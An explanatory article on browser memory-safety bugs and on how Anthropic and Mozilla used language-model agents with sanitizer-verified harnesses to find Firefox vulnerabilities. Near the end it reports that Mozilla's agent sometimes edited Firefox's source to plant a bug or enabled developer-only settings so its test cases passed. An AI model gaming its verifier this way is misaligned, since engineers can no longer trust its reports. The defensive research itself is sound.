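# Finding new memory-safety bugs in web browsers with frontier language models

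## What is a memory-safety bug, and how does one arise in a browser?

A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not access at that moment. Such bugs are common in C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer, and web browsers contain millions of lines of both. A browser also runs code and parses files from any website its user opens, so a hostile site can supply input that triggers a bug. Chromium's *Memory safety* analyzed 912 serious security bugs found since 2015 in the code Google Chrome is built on, and around 70% were memory-safety bugs. Half of those were use-after-frees, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Although the count is some years old, the use-after-free is still the first type of memory-safety bug to understand.

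For a long time, people found memory-safety bugs by reading code and running automated tests. In 2026, general-purpose language models began to find them in large numbers. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026), a single Firefox release fixed 271 security bugs identified by Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic.

### The parts of a browser

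A browser turns the text of a page into a picture in several stages. Firefox uses an engine called Gecko, and Mozilla's *Gecko* describes its parts. Gecko parses the page's HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of objects with one for each heading, image, button and so on. The style system computes every style property of every element. The layout code uses the DOM and the styles to build a second tree of positioned boxes, and the graphics code draws the boxes.

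Pages also contain JavaScript programs, which the browser's JavaScript engine (SpiderMonkey in Firefox, V8 in Chrome) runs. These programs can change the DOM while the browser is working on it, and many browser bugs arise this way. For example, a script may delete an element while the browser is computing its size.

*FuzzJIT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on testing JavaScript engines, describes how these engines run scripts quickly. A parser turns the script into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and an interpreter runs the bytecode while recording the types of the values it handles. Once a function has run often enough, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code fitted to those types. If an addition has only ever been given integers, the compiled code quickly checks that both values are integers and then performs a plain integer addition. If the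 check fails, the engine falls back to slower code that handles every case. The compiler also removes checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary, which makes the program faster but also makes it unsafe if the analysis is wrong.

Modern browsers divide this work among several processes, separately running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. A content process, which Chrome calls the renderer, parses pages and runs their scripts inside a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions. According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, a Firefox content process cannot start other programs and, with a few exceptions such as reading Firefox's own program files, cannot open files directly. The parent process, which Chrome calls the browser process, controls the browser and has the user's full privileges. When a page needs something that the sandbox forbids, its content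 process sends a message to the parent, which checks the request and carries it out. If the parent granted every request, the sandbox would be worthless, so the defence depends on the code that checks these messages as well as on the restrictions. Since 2021 Firefox has also kept websites apart from one another by loading pages from only one site in each content process.

Firefox's developers write its components in C++, JavaScript or Rust. Most of the page-handling code and the JavaScript engine are C++. JavaScript makes up most of the user interface, such as the menus and settings, and some of it runs in the parent process. Mozilla uses Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, for the style system among other parts. Debian's page for Mozilla's *refptr.rst*, a file in the Firefox 149 source, lists 7.4 million lines of C++, 6.8 million of JavaScript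 and 3.8 million of C in the whole package, including tests and bundled libraries, but gives no figure for Rust. Mozilla's Rust code also includes a helper for handling objects that belong to the C++ side, where the Rust compiler relies on the programmer to ensure that the object has not been freed.

### How C++ code allocates and releases memory

A running program keeps a function's local variables on the stack and releases their space when the function returns. Data that has to outlive the function goes on the heap. C++ frees stack memory automatically but leaves heap memory to the programmer, and *Top of the Heap* (2023) traces use-after-frees to that manual work.

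In C++, `new` allocates a block of heap memory for an object and returns a pointer, which is the block's address. `delete` returns the block to the allocator, the component that keeps track of free memory. The pointer still holds the old address, though the memory there may now be free or hold something else. Programmers call this a dangling pointer. Google (2022), in a post on scanning Chrome's memory for such pointers, showed the error in three lines of code that create an object, delete it, and then call one of its functions.

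Using memory after it has been freed is an easy mistake to spot in a three-line program. It is harder to spot in a browser, where the DOM tree, the layout code, a running animation and the page's own script may all point to the same element. None of them can safely delete the element without checking whether the others still use it.

Reference counting is one way to decide when to free an object. Each object stores a reference count. Code that needs the object to stay alive holds it through a strong pointer, which adds one to the count when it is created and subtracts one when it is destroyed. When the count reaches zero, the program returns the object's memory to the allocator. C++ code can also use plain pointers, which are faster but don't change the count, so they don't keep the object alive.

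Reference counting can't free two objects while they hold strong pointers to each other, because neither count can reach zero. Firefox has a separate component, the cycle collector, that looks for these cycles and breaks them. JavaScript objects aren't reference-counted. Instead, the engine's garbage collector starts from the objects that are certainly in use, follows every pointer from them, and frees whatever it didn't reach.

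Garbage collection lets JavaScript programmers ignore memory management, but programmers writing the browser's underlying C++ still have to consider it. A C++ object that holds a JavaScript object must declare that it does, so that the collector can follow the pointer. Mozilla's *How to make a C++ class cycle collected* warns that forgetting a field can lead to use-after-free crashes. The collector may also move objects. In an example from Mozilla's *Static Analysis for Rooting and Heap Write Hazards*, a C++ function stores the address of a JavaScript object in a local variable, then calls another function, which triggers a collection several calls further down. The collector moves the object and updates every pointer it has a record of, but it has no record of the local variable, which now holds a stale address. Mozilla runs an automatic analysis to catch this pattern before the code ships.

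### A use-after-free, step by step

The following example is invented and simpler than real browser code. A page can show a panel, and the browser has a function that closes it. Before closing the panel, the browser lets the page's script react.

```
closePanel(document):
1    panel = document.panel        // plain pointer, count stays at 1
2    runPageScript("closing")      // the page's own code runs here
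3    panel.visible = false         // writes through the pointer
```

The page has registered this script:

```
when "closing" happens:
     document.removePanel()
```

The document holds the only strong pointer to the panel, so the count starts at 1.

| Moment | Reference count | What is at the address stored in `panel` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After line 1 | 1 | The panel |
| The script calls `removePanel` | 0 | Free memory |
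| The browser creates another object | none | Free memory, or the new object |
| Line 3 | none | The write changes whatever is there |

Line 3 accesses the wrong memory because it uses a plain pointer kept from before line 2, a call during which the page's code can do anything the web allows. Line 3 has no error when read alone, and the script did nothing illegitimate, since a page may remove its own panel.

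Someone may have added line 2 after lines 1 and 3 were written, which is a common way for this bug to arise. Google (2022), in a post on protecting Chrome's pointers, observed that a use-after-free usually arises when one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long an object lives and another programmer's later change elsewhere makes it false. Neither change looks wrong to a reviewer who sees only that change.

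In the example, a piece of code makes a call that leads back into code that was not ready for it. Security researchers call this pattern re-entry. Zuckerbraun contributed an entry on it to the Common Weakness Enumeration, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of types of software flaw. In *Introducing CWE-1265* (2020), he wrote that such flaws frequently appear as use-after-frees.

One way to fix the example is to make the pointer on line 1 a strong one:

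```
1    panel = strong(document.panel)    // count rises to 2
```

When the script removes the panel, the count now falls to 1, so the memory stays allocated. Line 3 then hides a panel that is no longer on the page, which has no visible effect and is harmless. When the function returns, the strong pointer is destroyed, the count reaches 0, and the memory goes back to the allocator.

Mozilla has a checker for this that runs when Firefox's code compiles. Developers mark each function that can run a page's script, and the checker requires the same mark on every function that calls a marked one. Any reference-counted object passed to a marked function must have something that keeps it alive, usually a strong pointer on the stack. According to the comment at the top of the checker, it cannot tell which function a call through a stored function address will reach, and it does not catch script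 that runs while an object is being destroyed. Developers can also switch the rule off for a given function.

Another fix is to finish the browser's own work before running the script, so that the script cannot disturb a half-finished function. GCVE's *CWE-1265*, a copy of the catalogue entry, recommends this for any program that runs untrusted code in response to events. It is not always possible, because a page may need to save the panel's text before the panel closes, and web standards set the order of many events.

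Chrome has a defense against bugs of this kind that nobody has fixed. Its developers replaced more than 15,000 plain pointers with a type called MiraclePtr, which keeps a hidden count of the pointers of this type that lead to each object. If code deletes an object while such a pointer still leads to it, the allocator does not reuse the memory until the pointer is gone. The bug remains, and the program may still write to the deleted object, but no new object can occupy that memory. To limit the overhead, Google in 2022 protected only pointers stored as fields inside other objects. The pointer in the panel example is a local variable on the stack, so the 2022 version of MiraclePtr would not have helped.

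An attacker exploiting a use-after-free wants the freed memory to be reused. Google described the best outcome of such a bug as a clean crash and the worst as subtle breakage that somebody can exploit. The outcome depends largely on what occupies the memory when the program uses the stale pointer again. A page's script can create strings, arrays and elements freely, so its author has considerable influence over what ends up there. If it is data the attacker chose, the browser will treat it as the old object and read some of its bytes as sizes and others as addresses. C++ objects often lead to the addresses of functions that the program will call next. For this reason, MITRE's *CWE-416*, the catalogue entry for use-after-free, lists running the attacker's own code as a possible consequence, along with leaked data and crashes.

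### Other classes of memory-safety bug

In a use-after-free, the program accesses memory through an address that was once correct, but the memory has since been freed. *Secure by Design*, a Google report on memory safety (Rebert and Kern, 2024), calls such bugs temporal and distinguishes them from several other classes of memory-safety bug.

An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past the end of an object's memory, or before its start. C++ does not normally check that item 100 of an array exists before writing to it, so if the item doesn't exist, the write changes whatever is stored next to the array. V8's developers give an invented example in which browser code loops over an array and converts each item to a number. The conversion can run the page's script, which shortens the array, and the loop then keeps writing to memory the array used to occupy. As in the panel example, the cause is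 re-entry, but here the result is an out-of-bounds write.

Type confusion occurs when code treats an object of one type as if it were another. If the object stores a number where the other type stores an address, the program will use the number as an address. This can happen when a programmer converts a pointer to the wrong type, or when a script changes an object after the browser has checked its type.

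An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation does not fit in the space reserved for it. A 16-bit field holds values up to 65,535, and adding one more resets it to zero. The overflow does not itself corrupt memory, but the program may then use the result as a size or a position, and so reserve too little space or write in the wrong place. An HTML table with more than 65,535 rows caused an overflow of this kind in Firefox.

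A race condition is an error that depends on the order in which two parts of a program act. For example, one thread (a sequence of instructions that shares memory with other threads) checks that an object exists, another releases it, and the first then uses it. Rebert and Kern count this as a temporal bug, because the object had already been released, and reserve the term data race for unsynchronised access that breaks no other rule. Race conditions are hard to reproduce, since the same input may fail only once in a thousand runs.

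There are also reads of memory that the program never filled in, which can expose leftovers from earlier use.

Bugs in JIT compilers do not fit neatly into any of these classes. V8's developers write that their engine's vulnerabilities are rarely classic memory errors and are mostly subtle logic errors that an attacker can use to corrupt memory. Wang and colleagues describe an example in V8 involving a JavaScript function that returns the last position at which one string occurs in another. An empty string counts as occurring at the very end, but the compiler's table of possible results stopped one position short of that. The compiler used this wrong upper limit to conclude that a later array access could never fall outside the array, so it removed the check. The machine code it produced could then access memory outside the array, even though the compiler's own C++ code had broken no memory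 rule. Rewriting the compiler in Rust would not have helped, because Rust's guarantees cover the compiler's own memory and not the correctness of the code it generates.

### When the faulty code is JavaScript

Browser code written in JavaScript does not handle pointers directly. A garbage collector frees its objects and the engine checks every array access, so the code cannot cause a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access unless the engine has a bug. It can still have other serious security bugs, because the browser's own code runs with what Mozilla calls the system principal, which passes all of Firefox's web security checks. If such code in the parent process uses a value from a content process without validating it, an attacker can exploit it without corrupting memory.

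Prototype pollution is an example. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared template objects called prototypes. An attacker who changes a prototype changes every object that inherits from it, and privileged code may then read a value the attacker planted. According to Mozilla, researchers in recent years reported several Firefox sandbox escapes that used prototype pollution. Mozilla's engineers responded by freezing the prototypes in the parent process so that nothing can alter them.

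A memory error can stop the program with a precise report, which gives anyone searching for bugs clear evidence. Misplaced trust in JavaScript doesn't cause a crash, so somebody has to work out that the browser did something it should have refused.

### Fuzzers and sanitizers

A fuzzer is a program that runs software on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. For a browser, the inputs are web pages, scripts, images and fonts, which the fuzzer makes by following rules or altering existing files. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach something new to alter further. When an input causes a failure, the fuzzer or a developer cuts it down to a test case, a small page or script that reliably triggers the bug.

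Memory errors often cause no visible failure. In the panel example, line 3 might write into free memory and the browser would keep running. A sanitizer exposes such errors through checks that the compiler builds into a test version of the program, which stop the program when it misuses memory. The usual one, AddressSanitizer, records which bytes the program may use and checks each read and write against that record. It also surrounds objects with forbidden strips to catch accesses just outside them, and delays the reuse of released memory so that accesses through stale pointers are more likely to be caught. The checks slow the program down, so they are kept to test versions.

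The sanitizer can detect only errors that occur while the program runs, so it relies on the fuzzer to supply inputs that trigger them. Without the sanitizer, the fuzzer would miss errors that do not crash the program. MITRE notes that such tools report the error condition, not the mistake that caused it. In the panel example, AddressSanitizer would identify the write on line 3 and the place where the memory was released, but a developer would still have to work out that line 1 needs to change.

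Fuzzers also miss bugs. In 2023, attackers were already exploiting a flaw in a WebP image library when its maintainers learned of it, even though fuzzing had covered 97.55% of the file containing the flaw, according to Rebert and Kern. A fuzzer can run a line of code without reaching the state in which that line fails. JIT compiler bugs are also hard to detect because a wrong result may not cause a memory error until much later. Wang and colleagues therefore built a fuzzer that runs each script before and after compilation and compares the results. In a month, it found 33 new bugs in four JavaScript engines, two of them in SpiderMonkey.

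### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and exploits

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Some memory-safety bugs are not vulnerabilities, because no web page can reach the faulty line or because the browser always crashes before anything worse happens. Rebert and Kern count a bug as a vulnerability if the program can reach the faulty state while processing input that an adversary controls. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of before the maintainers have a fix. Rebert and Kern cite a count by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, in which memory-safety bugs made up 68% of the zero-days that attackers had been caught using.

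A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a vulnerability, but one number can cover many bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, and three CVE numbers for Firefox 150 covered 316 of them. Some browser makers assign no numbers to bugs they find themselves. A count of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs a browser had.

An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. One vulnerability is usually not enough against a browser, because an attacker who takes over a content process is still inside the sandbox. To get further, the attacker needs either a flaw in the operating system or a sandbox escape, which is a bug that lets a compromised content process gain the privileges of the parent process. An exploit that uses several vulnerabilities in sequence is called an exploit chain. According to V8's developers, all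 the Chrome exploits that defenders caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, and 60% of those initial vulnerabilities were in V8.

In 2022, Google sorted 100 recent serious Chrome bugs by process and found more in the browser process, Chrome's parent process, than in the renderer. Use-after-frees were the largest group in the browser process, but Google's engineers expected them to be harder to exploit there because a web page has much less influence over how that process arranges its memory.

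## Why is a mature browser a demanding target?

Browser bugs are valuable to attackers because a browser runs code from strangers every time its user opens a page. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how attackers can reach the C and C++ code of Chrome, Firefox and Safari. It sorts browser input into five kinds: binary files such as images and fonts, documents, scripts, the user's clicks and key presses, and messages between the browser's own processes. A hostile site fully controls the first three. It can influence clicks and key presses only by persuading the user, and it controls messages between processes only after taking over the process that sends them.

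The same variety makes a browser hard to search for bugs. Zheng and colleagues counted about 10 million lines of code in Chrome's HTML engine, 3 million in the JavaScript engine, 12 million in the browser process and 33 million in the graphics code. Their figures for all nine components add up to about 68 million lines. Reading one file at a time would not be enough, because many bugs depend on features that different people wrote years apart. One bug in Firefox's `<legend>` element, which captions a group of form fields, went unnoticed for 15 years. According to Mozilla, triggering it takes a careful combination of recursion limits, properties that a script adds to an element, and the cycle collector.

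New features also bring new bugs. Reports of memory corruption in browsers' handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that pages can use alongside JavaScript, stayed in single digits each year through 2023. They rose to 37 in 2024, an increase that Zheng and colleagues link to several WebAssembly features that browsers had just shipped.

The JavaScript engine's optimizing compiler adds another difficulty because it can wrongly remove a safety check without misusing memory itself. In the earlier example of a loop that writes past the end of an array, the compiler would remove the check if its description of the number conversion left out that the conversion can run the page's script, and a reviewer would have to notice that omission. V8's developers wrote that roughly half the bugs people had found and exploited in V8 affected one of its compilers. They also wrote that removing the compilers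 and rewriting the rest of the engine in a memory-safe language could work, but would slow the engine by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more, depending on the workload.

### Testing before language models

Browser makers and academics had been fuzzing browsers and their libraries continuously for a decade, and had found tens of thousands of memory-safety bugs. They had tested some parts more than others. Zheng and colleagues compared 2,233 reports of memory corruption in Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025 with the share of Chromium's lines of code that its fuzzers reach.

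| Part of Chromium | Lines reached by fuzzers | Reports of memory corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript engine (V8) | 64.7% | 312 |
| Parsing, layout and document functions | 41.5% | 400 |
| Web APIs, such as graphics, audio and video calls | 17.4% | 485 |
| Browser windows, menus and dialogs | 14.3% | 201 |

The report counts include some Firefox bugs, while the coverage figures are for Chromium alone, so the table is weak evidence of how well Mozilla's fuzzers do. The most heavily fuzzed part was not the one with the most reports. Some of the gaps in coverage had simple causes. Chromium's developers had a fuzzer that builds web pages from written rules. They had rules for WebGL, the interface pages use to draw 3D graphics, but the fuzzer's configuration did not load them, and coverage of the WebGL module was 0.1%. Researchers outside the companies had mostly worked on the parts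 that were already well tested. Of the specialised fuzzers in the survey, 20 target JavaScript or WebAssembly engines, one targets the boundary of V8's internal sandbox, and none targets the user interface.

Developers also use static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Firefox's build includes many custom checks of this kind. Mozilla also tried a more ambitious check, meant to follow untrusted data through the program to a dangerous operation, but in a December 2025 post, its Firefox security team and a maintainer of the analyzer reported less progress than they had hoped. Browser code is full of calls whose destination depends on an object's type at run time, and the destination is often in another file. An analyzer that cannot tell where a call leads has to discard much of what it has worked out so far.

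Mozilla's security staff also inspect code by hand, though Zheng and colleagues note that such audits depend on how well the reviewer knows the component and cover only a fraction of the code. Mozilla has also paid outside researchers for bug reports for more than two decades. Its March 2026 bug bounty rules require a simple, reproducible test case, such as one that fails in an AddressSanitizer build. The rules also give Mozilla's own automated tools seven days to find a bug first, because some researchers had been racing those tools to report the same bugs.

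All this work produced 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes in a typical month of 2025, according to Mozilla's chart of fixes shipped. That is the baseline for judging the language models' results. It measures how fast people and their tools were finding and fixing bugs, but does not directly measure how many remained. The fixes varied in severity. In Anthropic's report *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) put 14 high-severity vulnerabilities at almost a fifth of all the high-severity ones fixed in Firefox in 2025, which implies a little over 70 for the year.

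Memory errors account for a large share of serious browser bugs, but the exact share depends on which bugs are counted. Chromium's figure of around 70% dates from May 2020 and covers only bugs of high or critical severity. In the newer collection by Zheng and colleagues, which is not limited by severity and includes Firefox, memory corruption makes up 2,233 of 4,099 reports, or 54%. Chrome still has use-after-frees. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that they made up 12 of the 28 vulnerabilities fixed in one update.

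### Sandboxes and site isolation

Because testing could not find every bug, browser makers also redesigned their browsers to limit the harm from those that remained. Suppose the panel bug from the previous section were real and an attacker used it to run code in a content process. The sandbox would keep the attacker away from the user's files. Site isolation, which puts different sites in separate processes, would protect an email account open in another tab.

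Both defences work only at the boundaries between processes, and every extra process uses memory. Chromium's developers wrote in 2020 that they were reaching the limits of this approach, especially on Android, where more browser processes make the system close other apps and tabs more often. Some processes also serve many sites. Chrome's network service, for example, parses data from every server the browser contacts, so a use-after-free there could expose more than one site.

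Some risky code also runs with more privilege than it should. Firefox checks websites' security certificates in the parent process, and Zheng and colleagues found seven reports of memory corruption there that affected the parent directly. Firefox's graphics process was sandboxed only on Windows, though Mozilla said in March 2026 that it would release a sandboxed version for all operating systems that year.

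### RLBox and Rust

According to *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020), Firefox and other major browsers rely on dozens of outside libraries to handle audio, video, images and other content, and these libraries are a frequent source of vulnerabilities. Giving each library its own process would take too much memory and programming work, so the paper proposes RLBox, which confines a library within the process that uses it.

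Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) describes how the build system compiles the library to WebAssembly, translates the result into C, and compiles that C with the rest of Firefox. The WebAssembly step prevents the library from accessing memory outside its assigned region or jumping to unexpected parts of the program. A use-after-free in the library can therefore corrupt the library's own data, but not Firefox's.

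The library can also return a harmful value, so Firefox has to check whatever comes out of the region. In 2026, language models found a gap in the code that performs some of these checks, and this gap allowed an escape from RLBox. The method also does not suit libraries that share a lot of memory with the browser or need to run at full speed. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists six confined libraries, which handle tasks such as font rendering, spell checking, XML parsing and audio decoding.

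Rust's compiler prevents most use-after-frees before the program runs. It tracks which part of a program owns each value, and rejects code that could use a reference after the owner has released the value. It would reject a direct Rust translation of the panel function, because line 2 could change the document while the function still held a reference into it. The programmer would have to keep the panel alive explicitly, or look it up again after the script had run.

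Rewriting a browser in Rust is slow, so developers choose to rewrite components that handle risky input. Bawa (2026) reported in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that Chrome had finished replacing its PNG decoder with one written in Rust. Chrome's developers have also begun a Rust rewrite of the browser-process code that controls what each renderer may access.

### Chrome's protected pointers

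Most of Chrome's code will remain C++ for a long time, and MiraclePtr is meant to protect that code against use-after-frees. It prevents the allocator from reusing a deleted object's memory while a protected pointer still points to it. Chrome also overwrites the deleted object with a fixed pattern of bits. If the program later reads part of that pattern as an address, the address is usually invalid and the process crashes.

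Google (2024) reviewed 168 use-after-free reports received since MiraclePtr launched in 2022, excluding bugs in sandboxed renderers, and found that the defence had made 57% of them unexploitable. Part of that came from extending the protection to pointers that code stores for a later function call, which covered 39 more bugs than the original version. MiraclePtr increased the browser process's memory use by 5.5% to 8% on desktop computers. While investigating the crashes, Google's engineers discovered five of the six critical vulnerabilities identified in Chrome's main release in one year.

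MiraclePtr's apparent effect is largest in Chrome's user interface. Reports of memory corruption there rose from 2 in 2016 to 112 in 2022, then fell to 47, 22 and 7 over the next three years. About 90% of these reports were use-after-frees, and Zheng and colleagues credit MiraclePtr with the fall. The number of mistakes in the code may have changed much less, because Google now gives bugs a lower severity rating if MiraclePtr protects against them, so researchers have less reason to look for them.

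### The V8 sandbox

A compiler error in V8 can still corrupt memory inside a renderer despite the defences above. V8's developers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes corrupt JavaScript objects, and use the V8 sandbox to try to stop the damage from spreading to the rest of the process. This sandbox is separate from the operating-system sandbox around the whole renderer.

V8 reserves one terabyte of addresses for JavaScript objects and their data. Each object in this region stores the location of its data as a 40-bit offset from the start of the region, instead of a full address. Forty bits can only express positions within one terabyte, so even if an attacker overwrites the offset, it still leads to somewhere inside the region. For data outside the region, the object stores only a position in a table. The table holds the real addresses, which the attacker can't reach.

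A use-after-free among JavaScript objects can still let an attacker change anything inside the V8 sandbox's memory region. V8's documentation does not count that as a sandbox failure, but it generally does count corrupting memory outside the region. To attack the rest of the renderer, the attacker needs another bug that crosses this boundary, and then another to leave the renderer. V8's developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less from the sandbox. They also wrote that nearly all the boundary bugs known by 2024 were ordinary memory errors, such as missing array checks, which existing tools can catch more easily than compiler mistakes. Zheng and colleagues counted 73 reports of such bugs.

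### An escape route that Mozilla had closed

Mozilla has direct evidence that one of its design changes stopped language models. The change originated with the 2022 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where Manfred Paul broke into Firefox with an exploit chain. Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, noted that both vulnerabilities in the chain were in code written in JavaScript and involved prototypes.

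The sandbox escape exploited a flaw in the parent process's code for website notifications. That code used an unchecked string from a content process to look up an entry in a JavaScript object. A compromised content process could send a string that led to the shared prototype instead of an ordinary entry, and so pollute the prototype. In Mozilla's *Spot fix for pwn2own-2022 sandbox escape*, the engineers decided to repair the notification code at once and deal with the general problem later. Even this small repair took two attempts, because the first missed notifications that Firefox reloads from disk after a restart.

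The general fix arrived in Firefox 102, and Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global* records its development. Sealing a JavaScript object prevents code from adding or removing properties, and freezing it also prevents changes to existing values. A comment in a copy of the patch on a Tor Project mailing list describes freezing certain built-in constructors (functions that create objects such as arrays) and sealing their prototypes. If any privileged code mishandles a string from a content process, the engine does not add the planted property.

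The first version of the change was broader and broke a library that Firefox's tests use, because the library redefines a built-in function. The engineers then limited the change to three built-in types in the environment that Firefox's privileged modules share, and left out browser windows. They planned to extend it later, and by 2026 Mozilla described the parent process's prototypes as frozen by default.

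When Mozilla's engineers used language models to look for sandbox escapes in 2026, they saw in the logs many attempts to use prototype pollution, which this design had blocked. They did not report a count or a comparison with an unprotected version of Firefox, so it is unclear how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded. The attempts are still good evidence for fixing a whole class of bugs at once. A model can try a known technique wherever the parent process reads a message, and engineers fixing bugs individually would have to find every vulnerable place before the model did. The change closed only one of several routes out of the sandbox, and the models found others, including race conditions in the code that handles messages to the parent process.

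### Why Anthropic chose Firefox

Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic turned to Firefox because their existing tests had become too easy. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Claude models had also found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in other open-source software, much of it well tested. The researchers wanted a target with more technically complex bugs, and they considered Firefox one of the most thoroughly tested and secure open-source projects in the world. Hundreds of millions of people also depend on it to handle untrusted pages safely.

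The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities in earlier versions of the code, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. The model might have seen descriptions of those bugs in its training data, so they then asked it to find unreported bugs in the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs untrusted code from every site and which they could analyze separately from the rest of the browser.

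## How is a language model set to search millions of lines of code?

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a browser for bugs, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it a task, tools, a build to test and a check on its results. Inside a harness the model works as an agent, which means it chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic and Mozilla built similar harnesses for Firefox. Both start the model on a small part of the code and instruct it to prove that a bug exists by triggering it.

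### The search loop

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. The researchers start a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, which holds the program and its source code. In it they run Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models work on software, and essentially ask the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It can also add debugging code or use a debugger. It finishes by reporting either that it found no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it.

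Mozilla's prompt is more pointed. It states that "there is a bug in this part of the code" and asks for a test case, which Mozilla calls the essence of the loop even after months of added tooling. In pseudocode, the search looks roughly like this:

```
search(target):
    tell the model that target contains a security bug
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        the model reads target and any related code it wants
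        the model forms a hypothesis about a bug
        the model writes a test case
        result = run the test case in a sanitizer build
        if result shows a memory error:
            if a second agent accepts the test case as fair:
                return the test case and a report
        give result back to the model
    return "nothing found"
```

The model decides when to read code and when to run something, so the order of steps varies. It may run several small tests just to learn how a feature behaves.

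The budget matters because an agent may need many attempts to find a bug. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026), an interview about Mozilla's system, describes an agent working on the `<legend>` element that crashed the browser only with its fourteenth test case. With a limit of ten attempts, it would have missed that bug. But most runs find nothing important, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will find something. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system, for under $20,000, or an average of less than $20 a run. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they had to pay for the other runs too.

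### One invented file

The following example is invented, like the panel example earlier. A browser has a slideshow element, and one of its source files contains these two functions:

```
showSlide(n):
1    slides[n].display()

nextSlide():
2    slide = slides[current]          // plain pointer
3    runPageScript("slidechange")     // the page's own code runs here
4    slide.hide()
5    current = current + 1
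```

The harness gives the model this file. The model first flags a possible out-of-bounds read in line 1, which never checks whether slide `n` exists. It writes a page with three slides and a script that requests slide 100. The sanitizer build opens the page and reports no error. The model then finds the code that calls `showSlide` in another file, where a function receives the page's request and ignores any number larger than the slide count. No other code calls `showSlide`, so the model drops the hypothesis.

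It then notices that line 2 stores a plain pointer and line 3 runs the page's script. If the script removes the current slide, line 4 should use freed memory. The model writes this script:

```
when "slidechange" happens:
     old = show.getSlide(0)
     old.remove()
```

Again nothing happens. This time the hypothesis is correct and the test case is at fault. The script stored the slide in the variable `old`, and that variable keeps the slide alive until after line 4 has run. The model works this out by reading how the browser connects script variables to C++ objects, and it replaces the two lines with one:

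```
when "slidechange" happens:
     show.removeSlideAt(0)
```

Nothing now keeps the slide in memory. AddressSanitizer stops the browser at line 4, reports a use-after-free, and identifies `removeSlideAt` as the function that freed the memory. The harness saves the page as evidence.

The first two test cases each produced an ordinary page that did not crash, but the model had to abandon the hypothesis behind the first and keep the one behind the second. It could easily have given up on a real bug after the second test, so "nothing found" is only weak evidence that a file is safe.

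### Why the check matters more than the prompt

Ben Asher and colleagues define a task verifier as a trusted method of confirming whether an agent's output achieves its goal. In the slideshow example, the verifier is the sanitizer build. They found that Claude works best when it can check its own work with another tool, because the tool's results show during the search whether it is making progress.

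The verifier also keeps most false reports from reaching engineers. Mozilla's prompt states that a bug exists, which is probably false for most files. Suppose engineers give the prompt to a model for each of 6,000 files, about the number of C++ files that Anthropic scanned in Firefox, and only 100 of them contain a bug the model can find. A model that treated the statement as true and could not run anything might write 6,000 plausible reports, 5,900 of them wrong. A person at Google used to need from 5 minutes to more than 30 to triage one security report. At those rates, the wrong reports would take between about 490 and 2,950 hours to triage. If the harness accepts only reports with a test case that fails in a sanitizer build, it rejects nearly all of the wrong ones, so the false statement in the prompt wastes only computing time.

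Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked older models to audit risky code by reading it, but the method produced too many false positives to be practical. They credit the improvement since then to harnesses that create and run test cases, along with better models. The prompts stayed simple, and Mozilla advises other projects to start with very simple ones. This is not a controlled comparison of prompts and harnesses, since the models improved over the same period. Still, better wording seems unlikely to replace running test cases, because a model told to be careful may still be wrong about whether it was.

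A verifier is only useful if the model cannot get around it. Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers who built Mozilla's system, told Vo that the agent sometimes edited Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability and then reported it, and at other times turned on settings meant only for developers. Both produce real crashes, but only in versions or configurations of Firefox that users don't run. Mozilla therefore added a second agent that examines each successful test case for altered source code, unrealistic settings and invalid assumptions.

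Anthropic's harness also ends with a second agent, but its purpose is to discard genuine bugs that affect almost nobody. Carlini and colleagues give the agent the finished report and ask whether the bug is "real and interesting".

Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure. Mozilla has published the tools its agents can use as *Firefox security audit MCP tools*. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of connecting models to other software. One tool opens a test page in an AddressSanitizer build of Firefox and discards crashes that match a list of known, uninteresting ones, such as hangs while the browser shuts down. Another runs a script in the JavaScript engine alone and records a crash only if the operating system killed the program or a sanitizer reported something. It does not count a script that stops with an ordinary error message because of a mistake in its code.

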